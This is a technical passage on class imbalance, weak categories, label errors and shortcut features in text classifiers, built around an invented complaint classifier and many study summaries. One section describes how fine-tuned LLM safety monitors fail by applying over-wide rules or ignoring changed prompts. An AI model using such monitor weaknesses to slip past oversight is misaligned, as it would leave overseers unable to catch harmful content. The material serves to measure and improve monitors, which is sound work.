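Class weights and logit adjustment are meant to produce the same shift as the correction after training. Weighting complaints nine times as heavily as other messages multiplies the learned odds by nine, at least while the model can still reduce errors on one class by making more on the other. Logit adjustment adds ln 0.1, or −2.3, to the score for complaints and ln 0.9, or −0.1, to the score for other messages. To compensate, the model has to raise its own scores for complaints by about 2.2. After training, the developer drops the added terms and the higher scores remain. Applying the correction for equal proportions on top of either remedy would shift the odds twice.

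Focal loss emphasizes hard examples, regardless of class, by reducing the loss on easy ones more. With γ = 2, it multiplies the loss by 0.01 when the model assigns the example's label a probability of 0.9, and by 0.81 when that probability is 0.1. Rare classes benefit if their examples are harder, but focal loss also emphasizes ordinary messages with wrong labels, because those are hard too.

Repeating, removing or reweighting examples gives the model no new information about complaints. Synthetic texts may add variety if the program that writes them can produce kinds of complaints that the training set lacks. Older methods, which replace, insert, swap or delete words in existing texts, add less variety. In the text-classification studies that Henning and colleagues surveyed, oversampling generally did better than undersampling, and simple word-level changes often helped.

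### Why class weights can lose their effect

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training but made little lasting difference. After 1,000 epochs, networks with different weights labelled about the same share of images as dogs. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weight settings agreed, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their seed. These figures are not quite comparable, because each weight setting's prediction was a majority vote over nine seeds. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise sentences with the same meaning.

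Once the model classifies every training example correctly, even heavily weighted examples can have little influence on training. An example's influence is proportional to its weight times 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. For a complaint with a weight of 9 and a p of 0.999, that product is only 0.009. Training can still lower the loss by scaling up all the scores, but this doesn't change any predicted labels.

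In the long run, the weight matters less and less for where the boundary between the classes lies. Let m be the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. When m is large, the loss is about e^(−m), and a weight of 9 turns this into

9 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln 9))

So the weight has the same effect as reducing m by a fixed 2.2, which is large when typical score differences are 4 but very small when they are 40. For linear models on data that a linear boundary can separate, earlier theory shows that the boundary approaches the one with the greatest distance to the nearest examples of each class. The position of that limiting boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

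Penalising large network weights, which limits how far the scores can grow, restored some of the class weights' effect, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect then depends on an unrelated setting, the strength of the penalty. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021), a reply to their work, formally explains why the effect fades during training. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still matter when training ends after a finite number of steps, as it always does in practice. Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few epochs, so class weights may still have an effect.

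In *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) accept the objection to plain class weights and propose losses that require different margins for different classes. These losses did better than plain weights and ordinary logit adjustment on three image datasets, but the paper has no results for text.

The complaint classifier still gets 50 training complaints wrong, so class weights would affect its training. They would probably raise recall on training complaints towards 100%, partly by making the model memorise more of them. Measuring recall on the held-out set is the only way to tell whether it would also rise on new complaints.

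### Results from text classification and a related field

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ustnlp16 at SemEval-2025 Task 9*, fine-tuned BERT to identify the product in short food-recall reports, where many products are very rare. Each percentage is the size to which they enlarged the smaller classes, as a share of the largest class.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 0.03 |
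| Oversampling to 10% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Oversampling to 50% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Oversampling to 100% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Word-level changes, to 20% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Word-level changes, to 100% | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Full oversampling was much worse than mild oversampling, perhaps because the model saw the same few texts repeatedly. It did almost no harm when the copies were altered instead of exact. Adding focal loss to either method made little difference. Longer training on the original reports might have produced part of the gains. The original model's macro-F1 of 0.03 suggests that it had barely learned the task, and with a fixed number of epochs, extra examples also mean extra updates.

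The gains tend to be smaller when the starting model is sound. In *AutoTail-BSFGM*, Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026) classified Chinese research papers by discipline, combining a loss that adjusts for class proportions with training on slightly perturbed inputs. For abstracts in 67 disciplines, accuracy rose by 1.42 points on the validation set but only 0.49 on the test set. For titles in 13 categories, balanced accuracy on the test set rose by 1.22 points, while plain accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. This trade-off can be expected when a method moves predictions from common classes to rare ones. Because the study made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the adjustment for class proportions.

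Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared six losses in 162 training runs on models that identify cell types from gene activity. On rare cell types, logit adjustment had higher recall than ordinary cross-entropy but the lowest precision of the six losses. A weighting scheme that accounts for diminishing returns from additional examples improved both, precision by 3.1 points and recall by 5.4. Focal loss hardly changed macro-F1.

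Dong and Zhong also report that the smallest classes gained most, and that a class's number of examples predicted its gain better than its share of the data did. Part of this pattern may be due to how they measured the gain. For each class, they took the best F1 among the six losses and subtracted the F1 from cross-entropy, which was one of the six. This difference can never be negative, and random variation makes it larger. Scores for small classes usually vary more, so they would show larger gains even if no loss were really better than cross-entropy.

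### A detailed comparison on app reviews

*Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) compares most of these remedies on the same small dataset of 1,090 sentences from reviews of 257 apps, labelled with eight emotions and "neutral". Joy occurs in 371 sentences, anger in 27 and fear in 24. A sentence can have up to three labels, so the model gives each emotion its own probability and normally assigns every emotion whose probability reaches 0.5.

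In ten-fold cross-validation on 938 sentences, the best single model, RoBERTa-large, had a macro-F1 of 0.387 and a micro-F1 of 0.697. Learning rates were chosen on a separate set of 152 sentences. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all emotions, so it mostly reflects the common ones. The model scored 0.80 on joy but never correctly identified fear, anger or surprise, and usually labelled such sentences as sadness.

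These results roughly fit the thresholds from word tagging. Each training run included about 20 sentences each for fear and anger and about 40 for surprise. Trust, with about 120, had an F1 of 0.69. But the thresholds also depend on the set-up. Nine BERT models, one per emotion, found at least a few examples of every emotion and had an average F1 of 0.450.

The table gives macro-F1 for the main remedies.

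| Remedy | One model for all emotions | One model per emotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0.450 |
| Weights on positive examples | 0.303 | 0.359 |
| Weights on each emotion's whole loss | 0.185 | 0.345 |
| Focal loss | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Undersampling, best setting | 0.394 | 0.414 |
| 100 synthetic reviews per emotion | 0.560 | 0.483 |
| 100 synthetic reviews and positive weights | 0.591 | 0.510 |
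| 100 synthetic reviews and focal loss | 0.582 | 0.530 |

The weight on positive examples was the number of sentences without the emotion divided by the number with it, or about 44 for fear. For fear, this adds ln 44, or 3.8, to the log-odds that the model should learn. With the cut-off still at 0.5, the single model predicted an average of 3.15 emotions per sentence, while the true average was 1.15. Precision fell to 0.242. Weighting an emotion's whole loss increases the penalty for false alarms and missed cases equally, so it does not shift the log-odds towards rare emotions.

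Synthetic reviews made the largest difference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 2,218 of them, and three annotators who checked a sample of 100 mostly agreed with the intended labels. With 100 synthetic reviews per emotion and positive weights, macro-F1 rose by 0.204, to 0.591. F1 rose from 0 to 0.501 for anger, 0.410 for fear and 0.346 for surprise. It did not fall for any common emotion. Most of the gain came from the first 50 reviews per emotion, which alone raised macro-F1 to 0.541.

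The synthetic reviews probably helped, but the measured gain of 0.204 may overstate their effect. Motger and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same sentences to choose the single model's best epoch and to score it, and that they chose the best remedy from the same results. The synthetic reviews also increased the amount of training. Three epochs on about 844 sentences in batches of 8 give only 317 updates, and adding 100 synthetic reviews per emotion roughly doubles that number. Training on the original sentences for six epochs would show how much of the gain came from the additional updates.

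Test data may also have leaked into training through the synthetic reviews. All ten folds used the same pool of these reviews, and the prompts that generated it included five real examples of each emotion. Unless those examples came from the 152 sentences set aside, some synthetic reviews may be modelled on sentences in the test folds. Five examples would be a fifth of all the real examples of fear.

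Only one of the ten prompted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did better than this. It had a macro-F1 of 0.642 when given the annotation guidelines and a few labelled sentences, but it also saw the full review, while the fine-tuned models saw only the sentence. The next best, GPT-5.2, scored 0.577. Gemini took 1.21 seconds per sentence, compared with about a thousandth of a second for RoBERTa. For a company with few labelled examples and few messages, prompting would be simpler. With millions of messages, using a large model once to write training examples would be much cheaper than using it to classify every message.

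Motger and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.5 throughout and note that calibrating a separate cut-off for each emotion could change some conclusions. This would be worth trying before the other remedies because it needs no new training, but the cut-off for fear would have to be chosen from about 20 examples.

### When class proportions hardly matter

Imbalance is not always harmful. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier on 5,000 generated pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. They varied either the class proportions or the amount of random noise in the training pictures, and tested every model on the same balanced set of 2,000 noise-free pictures.

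| Training pictures | Test accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions, no added noise | 97.7% | |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 97.5% | −0.2 points |
| 70%, 20% and 10% | 97.4% | −0.3 points |
| Equal proportions, moderate noise | 95.7% | −2.0 points |
| Equal proportions, strong noise | 76.9% | −20.8 points |

The models trained with strong noise still scored 98% on validation pictures with the same noise, so most of the 20.8-point drop came from the change between training and test pictures, not from a failure to learn from noisy ones. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13 points over three seeds.

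Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of change matters far more than its size. Their comparison of sizes is doubtful, because the measure in their appendix counts only changes in class proportions, so it would be close to zero for noise. But the experiment does show that a model can learn a rare class well when it has enough examples and the classes are very easy to tell apart. Even with 10% of the data, the smallest class had about 500 pictures, and an ideal classifier would have scored 99.8%. With so little overlap between classes, almost no picture is ambiguous enough for the class proportions to affect its label.

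The app reviews are at the other extreme. Some emotions have about 20 training examples, and even trained annotators disagree about the labels. The complaint classifier is in between. It has as many complaints as Khorasani and colleagues had pictures in their smallest class, but it can't separate complaints from other messages nearly as well.

Their experiment also changed the training data and kept the test set balanced, whereas the complaint classifier's class proportions changed in the validation set. The formula for the effect of class proportions applies to changes in the validation set. If recall were 97% for one class and 98% for the other, raising the weaker class's share from 10% to 50% would lower accuracy by only 0.4 points. The same change lowers the complaint classifier's accuracy by 20 points because its recalls are 50 points apart.

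## Categories on which the classifier fails

Accuracy can also differ between kinds of text within the same class. In the invented complaint classifier's validation set, messages about the new product category make up a fifth of the total but account for 100 of the 316 errors, or 32%. If the model classified these messages as accurately as those about familiar products, validation accuracy would rise by the 4.6 points attributed to the new category.

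### A table of categories

A developer can check whether a few categories account for most of the gap by tagging every training and held-out text with its category and counting the errors in each category. Suppose the company sells four familiar kinds of product. All the figures below are invented, and the intervals are Wilson intervals.

| Product | Training accuracy | Held-out messages | Complaints among them | Held-out accuracy | 95% interval | Share of held-out errors |
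|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 99.6% | 400 | 20 | 96.5% | 94–98% | 20% |
| Kitchen goods | 99.4% | 300 | 20 | 95.3% | 92–97% | 20% |
| Clothing | 98.8% | 200 | 20 | 90.0% | 85–93% | 29% |
| Furniture | 95.8% | 100 | 40 | 78.0% | 69–85% | 31% |

The classifier's accuracy is lowest on furniture messages, at 78%, because 40% of them are complaints. Across all categories, its recall is 48% for complaints and 98% for other messages. Those rates give an expected accuracy on furniture of 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 48% = 78%, which matches the observed score, so the share of complaints explains the low accuracy without any effect from furniture itself.

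The same calculation gives 93% for clothing, only 3 points more than the model scored. But almost all of this difference comes from complaints. The model found 4 of the 20 clothing complaints and 44 of the 80 complaints about other products. It is therefore better to make a separate table for each class, so that a category's share of complaints can't hide a problem or make one appear where there is none.

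Training accuracy helps narrow down the cause. The model correctly classifies 88 of the 100 clothing complaints in the training set, so it has memorised most of them. If it had done badly in training too, contradictory labels or too little training would be more likely causes.

### The worst of many small categories

If recall for clothing complaints were really 48%, the model would find 4 or fewer of 20 about 1% of the time. With four products, the chance that at least one does this badly is about 4%. Clothing is therefore worth checking further, though the result could still be luck.

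With more categories, luck becomes the more likely explanation for a low score in one of them. Suppose the company had instead sorted its 1,000 held-out messages into 50 categories of 20, and the model's true accuracy was 93% in every category. Each category would have a 4.7% chance of scoring 80% or less. The chance that at least one of the 50 would do so is 1 − 0.953^50, or 91%, and the chance that at least one would score 75% or less is 42%.

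One safeguard is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of categories. With 50 categories, a score is suspicious only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time, which here means 13 or fewer right out of 20. However, this misses moderate problems in small categories. Another option is to pick out the suspicious categories using one half of the held-out data and measure their accuracy on the other half. Cross-validation over all 6,000 messages would help most, because it would give held-out predictions for 120 clothing complaints instead of 20.

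### Where the errors go

A confusion matrix shows which class the model chose instead of the right one. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT to sort descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types, training on 170,623 events from before 2017 and testing on 37,709 later ones. The model correctly identified 1,720 of 2,990 assassinations. The paper's table shows 840 assassinations misclassified as armed assaults, while the text gives 757. Either way, this was the main error, and it is understandable because reports of both often describe gunmen opening fire.

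If the classifier often mistakes each of two classes for the other, the boundary between them is probably unclear. The cut-off or the class proportions may be the cause if nearly all the errors are in one direction, and a high AUC for the category would support this.

An AUC can show whether a different cut-off would help only if it is computed from the model's probabilities. Meher reports an AUC of 0.63 for hijackings, of which the model found only 26%, and suggests that a different cut-off might recover some of the missed events. But this AUC was probably computed from the model's yes-or-no answers, in which case it contains no information about other cut-offs. An AUC computed that way always equals the average of the share of target events found and the share of other events correctly left out. For hijackings, these shares are 26% and nearly 100%, which average to 0.63. The paper's other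 AUCs for this model fit the same pattern.

### Vaguely defined categories

When every model does badly on a category, the category's definition may be the problem. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognise seven kinds of harmful prompt, using labels from Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion weights. The table gives F1 on 1,176 test prompts that other people had labelled.

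| Category | Test prompts | MiniLM (22 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
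| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Performance on the last three categories stayed weak at every size. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the categories limit the results more than the models do. They blame the category's definition mainly in the case of harmful advice. The public standard they started from covers bad medical, legal and financial advice, and they had broadened it to include any harm that takes the form of advice. Models tended to label such prompts as safe, because the advice looks harmless by itself, or as illicit acts, because the advice was about such an act.

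This explanation is plausible, but the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. The small models learned from the large one's labels, so they would also learn its systematic errors. Wrong test labels would also lower every model's score, and nobody checked the test labels against human judgement after they were converted to the seven categories.

The wider definition of "harmful advice" can't explain the whole problem. Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.42 on the 1,176 prompts from the public standard's own benchmark, where the term presumably has its narrow meaning. F1 for harmful advice was roughly 0.20 on the full benchmark of 6,361 prompts, so returning to the narrow definition might double the score and still leave the category weak.

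A more direct test of a definition is to have two people label the same 100 texts using only the written rules. If they disagree on 20, a yes-or-no classifier can match both people on at most 80 texts and only one of them on the other 20, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%. If they agree on nearly every text, the definition is probably clear enough and the failure has another cause.

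### Residual classes

A residual class, such as "other" or "unknown", contains the texts that fit no other class. These texts may have little in common, and people can't work out from the class's name when to use it. In Meher's data, the human coders used "Unknown" for attacks whose type they could not determine.

Meher tested three commercial models on 2,000 events, using a prompt that listed the nine attack types. F1 for "Unknown" was 0.03 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for DeepSeek V3.2. On the same events, the fine-tuned ModernBERT scored 0.61 and ConfliBERT, an encoder trained on texts about armed conflict, scored 0.65. Gemini matched the fine-tuned models on bombings, with an F1 of 0.95, so it was not generally bad at the task. The labelled examples taught the encoders how the coders used "Unknown", which the prompt did not explain. A prompt with the coders'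 rules or a few examples might have narrowed the gap, but Meher did not try one.

Even after fine-tuning, ModernBERT labelled about 1,650 of the 4,328 "unknown" events in the full test set as armed assaults, and 1,050 armed assaults as "unknown". The share of events labelled "unknown" also rose, from 3.8% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards. News reports may have given less detail, or coders may have used the label more readily. If coders used it more readily, its meaning changed, and correcting for class proportions would not be enough.

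*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports a milder case. Its model only classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, so it never has to predict the residual category, "others". Its F1 on prompts with that tag was still only 79.8, the second lowest of 14 categories, compared with 98.7 on violence and physical harm.

### Label errors concentrated in one category

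If most of the wrong labels are in one category, a classifier can fail often on that category even when few labels are wrong overall. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, showed this with photographs from CIFAR-10, which they sorted into animals and objects. They relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of all the training labels wrong, and trained an image classifier until it fitted every training label. It misclassified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, while its results on the other animals were largely unaffected, even though the training labels did not distinguish cats from other animals.

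A simpler classifier shows how this can happen. If a program gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, a new picture of a cat will usually match a training picture of a cat, and 30% of those have the wrong label. Nakkiran and Bansal prove their claim for this kind of program and suspect that neural networks behave in a similarly local way.

As in the word-tagging experiments, stopping training earlier might avoid some of this damage if the labelling errors are random, but not if they follow a rule, such as labelling every complaint about clothing sizes as an ordinary message.

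Random and systematic labeling errors also look different in the table of categories. Suppose 30% of a category's labels are wrong at random, in both the training and the held-out set, and the model gives the wrong answer for a random 30% of new texts. In a two-class task, its answers match the held-out labels 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, although 70% of them are correct. Training accuracy would be near 100%. If the errors follow a rule, held-out accuracy is also high because the held-out labels contain the same mistakes, and the problem shows up only when someone else labels the validation set.

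A quick check is to relabel 50 texts from the suspect category without looking at the old labels. If 15 of the old labels are wrong, the category's true rate of labeling errors is probably between 19% and 44%. Repeating the check on another category shows whether the problem is specific to the first.

### Examples missing from one kind of text

A class can have enough examples overall but very few in one kind of text. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give the example of bankruptcy records. Small firms that fail may drop out of the data while those that survive stay in it, so bankruptcy looks rarer among small firms than it is.

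Let π1(x) be the probability that a member of the rare class with features x gets into the dataset, and π0(x) the same probability for the common class. Then

observed odds = [π1(x) / π0(x)] × true odds

so the log-odds in the data differ from the true ones by

ln(π1(x) / π0(x))

A single correction can remove this only if the ratio is the same for all texts, in which case this is a constant and the usual correction for class proportions removes it.

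Suppose the company keeps every email, but its call-centre staff write up only one complaint in ten, while they write up all other calls. The ratio is 1 for emails and 0.1 for call notes, and ln 0.1 is −2.3. The table shows an email and a call note that each have a true complaint probability of 0.50.

| Added to all log-odds | Probability for the email | Probability for the call note |
|---|---|---|
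| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Hosseininasab and Shugan also prove that the observed data alone can't separate the true probabilities from the distortion. If few call notes are complaints, callers may rarely complain, or staff may rarely record their complaints. Both explanations fit the same dataset, so neither a better model nor more data collected the same way can show which is correct.

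A matched held-out set misses the same kinds of examples as the training set because both come from the same pool. Hosseininasab and Shugan tested this on tabular data by deleting 95% of the rare class from the training sets, with more deletions in some regions than in others. Models trained on the remaining data scored higher than models trained on the full data in regions with few deletions, but much lower in regions with many. Held-out examples from the remaining data come mostly from regions with few deletions, so they made the models trained on that data look better than they were.

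Hosseininasab and Shugan propose training an ensemble of classifiers on different parts of the data. The ensemble did best under this kind of imbalance, but existing methods did best when the missing examples were spread evenly. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing something about how the data came about.

That knowledge has to come from outside the dataset, for example from an audit of the collection process or newly labelled texts. The company could label 200 calls from the original recordings. If 30% are complaints, compared with 4% of the call notes in the training data, the odds differ by a factor of about 10, and the developer can add 2.3 to the log-odds of a complaint for call notes only. This assumes that staff leave out all kinds of phone complaint equally often. If they mostly leave out the polite ones, the correction will be too small for those.

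### Rules that are too wide or outlast their prompt

Sometimes a model learns a different rule from the intended one even though the labels are correct. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with LoRA to answer a yes-or-no question about a conversation. Models trained on a single task failed in two ways.

Martin and Roger use the term "overflowing" for when a model applies a wider rule than its prompt states. After they trained a model to recognise requests for help with cyber attacks, it began to flag conversations about chemical harm and misinformation, although the prompt asked only about cyber attacks. This probably happened because the training data contained harmful and harmless cyber requests but no other kinds of harm, so "any harmful request" and "harmful cyber request" fit the labels equally well.

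Martin and Roger use the term "sticking" for when a model keeps applying the rule it learned in fine-tuning after the prompt has changed. When they asked their trained model whether the user in a conversation was French, it still answered yes for harmful conversations, though it would have answered correctly before fine-tuning. This happened when the conversations closely resembled the training texts.

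*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) found that biases toward a class can carry over from one task to another. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on product reviews, then tested it on film reviews, half of them positive. A model trained on the natural mix of product reviews, about 20% of them negative, scored 77% on the film reviews. A model trained on 50% negative reviews scored 58%, because it labeled too many film reviews negative. Negative product reviews also tended to be longer than positive ones, so part of this bias may have been a response to length.

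To test for an over-wide rule, the developer gives the model texts from neighbouring categories that should get a "no", and counts the false alarms in each category. *Shieldstral* (2026) includes this test in its evaluation, which uses one fixed question for each of 90 categories of harm. The model gets the same question for texts that belong to the category and for texts that don't, so detecting unsafe content in general is not enough to answer correctly. To test for a persistent rule, the developer keeps the texts and changes the question. This test applies only to models that read a prompt, because a classification head always answers the same question.

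Martin and Roger largely removed both failures by training the model on general instructions after the classification task, and performance on the task fell only slightly. The order matters because a classification example contributes one token to the loss, while an answer in their instruction data averaged about 4,000 tokens. When they shuffled the two kinds of data together, the instructions outweighed the classification examples. They tested only a few tasks and mostly one family of models, so a developer who uses this remedy should repeat both tests afterwards.

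An encoder with a classification head can't follow instructions, so it has to learn from examples. If the training data included texts from neighbouring categories, labelled "no", a rule that is too broad would give wrong answers during training.

### Leaving a category out of training

Leave-one-category-out testing measures how well a classifier handles a kind of text that it has never trained on. *LOKI* (2025) uses it for search queries that lead to scam websites. The test covers five of the study's ten scam categories, and each of the five runs trains on four and tests on the fifth. The categories must cut across the classes or form part of a larger class, because a model with a classification head cannot predict a class that was missing from its training data.

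In one variant, Islam and Surdeanu removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data at once. They then tested their model, based on a version of DeBERTa with 86 million weights, on labeling prompts about these topics as safe or unsafe.

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
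| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The model had evidently learned enough about unsafe prompts from the rest of the data to handle three of the four topics. It failed on copyright, perhaps because a request for the full text of a book contains nothing that sounds dangerous. An average over the four topics would have hidden this failure.

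*Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports that Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters mostly kept their performance on an emotion left out of training, though the smaller model's results varied more. These models score the intensity of an emotion instead of choosing a class. The study also removed the left-out emotion from the validation set used to choose between models, so the supposedly unseen category did not affect that choice.

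Holding out each familiar product in turn would have indicated in advance how well the complaint classifier handles new ones. If accuracy on the held-out product had dropped to around 50% each time, the low accuracy on the new product category would have been expected. If it had stayed high, something about the new category, such as its labels, would be unusual.

The test can also show whether a category's own examples are useful. If accuracy on clothing stays the same after training without the clothing messages, more messages of the same kind probably won't help. If it rises, the labels on those messages may be lowering accuracy, though confirming this requires test labels that someone has checked. As with other splits, a fair comparison needs training sets of the same size.

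### Matching the remedy to the cause

Redefining a category makes sense when people can't apply its definition consistently. Cruz Filho and colleagues propose to limit harmful advice to the standard's narrow meaning and to move advice on committing an act to the category of that act. For violent and nonviolent crime, which their models confused in both directions, they recommend clearer instructions for annotators instead of a new category. *Shieldstral* recommends that categories not overlap, that they differ by type of harm instead of severity, and that their names describe concrete actions. After a definition changes, someone has to relabel the affected training and test texts, and the old and new models can be compared only on the new labels.

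Merging two categories removes all the confusion between them, so accuracy rises even if the model has learned nothing new. The developer can calculate this gain without retraining by merging the labels in the old model's confusion matrix. For Meher's data, combining assassinations with armed assaults would remove more than 1,000 errors, counting both directions, but it would make the classifier useless to anyone who studies targeted killings. For Cruz Filho and colleagues' models, merging kinds of harm would achieve less, because when the models misclassified a harmful prompt, they usually labelled it safe. Lowering the cut-off for labelling a prompt harmful would catch more of these, but it would also flag more harmless prompts.

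Relabelling fixes local label errors and can take little work. The company's training set has only 1,000 clothing messages, so checking them all takes a fifth of the work of checking the whole set. The held-out clothing messages need the same check, or correct answers from the repaired model will be counted as errors.

If the labels are correct but the category has too few examples or too little variety, it needs new examples, and a targeted search can find them with less labelling. Only 2% of the company's messages are clothing complaints, so finding 100 more by labelling random messages would take about 5,000 labels. Labelling only clothing messages, a tenth of which are complaints, would take about 1,000. Labelling only messages that the current model scores as likely complaints would take fewer still, but it would mostly find the kinds of complaint that the model can already detect.

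Adding only the 100 new complaints, without the 900 ordinary clothing messages found along the way, would double the odds of a complaint among clothing messages in the training data, from 100:900 to 200:900, and leave the odds for other products unchanged. The model could then learn that a mention of clothing is itself a sign of a complaint. Adding all 1,000 messages avoids this. If the company wants to add only the complaints, it can subtract ln 2, or about 0.7, from the model's log-odds of a complaint for each clothing message after training.

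## Shortcuts that work only on the training sources

Adding only the clothing complaints could teach the model a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Features that identify a text's source often become shortcuts. If every text from one website, dataset or channel has the same label, anything that identifies the source also predicts the label. A model that relies on these features does well on a matched held-out set, where the same link holds, but can fail on texts from other sources.

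### How a shortcut forms

Another invented dataset has 500 complaints, all sent through a web form, and 500 other messages, all sent through a chat window. The form adds "Order ref:" to every message it receives. The word "broken" occurs in 150 of the complaints and 30 of the chat messages.

Suppose a bag-of-words classifier starts by giving each class a probability of 0.5. Each message then pushes the weight of every word in it by 1 − p, where p is again the probability of the correct class. The push is towards "complaint" if the message is a complaint and away from it otherwise. The total push is 500 × 0.5 = 250 on "Order ref:" and (150 − 30) × 0.5 = 60 on "broken", so the weight of "Order ref:", which marks the form, grows about four times as fast. Once the correct classes have a probability of 0.95, the push on "broken" has shrunk to 120 × 0.05 = 6, because there is little loss left to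 reduce.

The classifier would score close to 100% on a random held-out sample of these messages. But a complaint sent by chat has no "Order ref:", so the classifier would probably label it an ordinary message. More data of the same kind would not help, because every complaint in it would come through the form and every ordinary message through chat. Only complaints sent by chat or ordinary messages sent through the form could distinguish a rule that detects complaints from one that detects the form.

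In a widely used fake-news dataset, the 21,417 real articles come from the Reuters news agency, and the 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, removed the agency's name, the subject field and exact duplicates, then trained DistilBERT and a linear bag-of-words classifier on three splits. F1 scores are for the fake class.

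| Test articles | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, AUC | Linear classifier, F1 | Linear classifier, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Later articles | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| New topics | 0.259 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.987 |

When the test articles covered new topics, DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, because the validation articles came from the same topics as the training articles. On the test articles, it found nearly all the fakes but also labelled about 77% of the real articles as fake, so its accuracy was about 32%. Four more seeds gave similar results. Splitting by date did not expose the problem, probably because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period.

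Part of the drop in F1 comes from class proportions, since fakes made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of the articles on new topics. If fakes had made up 46% of those articles too, F1 would have been 0.94 for the linear classifier but only 0.69 for DistilBERT, the more powerful model, which had scored slightly higher on the random split. Reuters wrote the real articles on both the old and the new topics, so a model that had learned only the agency's style should have classified them correctly. DistilBERT had probably also learned to associate "real" with US politics, the topic of the Reuters training articles.

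Verma then took models trained on the whole dataset and tested them on the 1,267 short political statements in the test set of LIAR, a collection fact-checked by PolitiFact. All the AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than labelling every statement true. The LIAR statements were also shorter than the training texts (18 words on average, compared with 415), so the test can't show how much of the failure is due to the change of source alone.

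Article length can be a shortcut. In an Urdu news dataset examined in *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026), fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, was fine-tuned on this dataset and had an F1 of 0.929 on its held-out articles. On a second Urdu dataset, where both classes averaged 160 to 170 words, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake. Half of them were real, so its accuracy must have been about 50%. Length is a plausible explanation, because nearly every article in the second dataset would be long by the standards of the first, though other differences between the datasets could have contributed.

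### Annotation artefacts and the HANS test

Researchers studied shortcuts early on in natural language inference, the task MNLI was built for. Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. For MNLI and the older SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it, and one that does neither.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the labels describe how each hypothesis relates to its premise, the classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI without seeing the premises, compared with a majority baseline of about 35%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had introduced wording patterns that correlated with the labels, known as annotation artefacts.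 They often added "no", "nobody" or "never" to contradict a premise, and often invented a purpose or a cause to write a neutral sentence.

Gururangan and colleagues then retested three models that read both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest. This gap is consistent with the model relying partly on artefacts, although pairs without an obvious clue may also be harder for other reasons.

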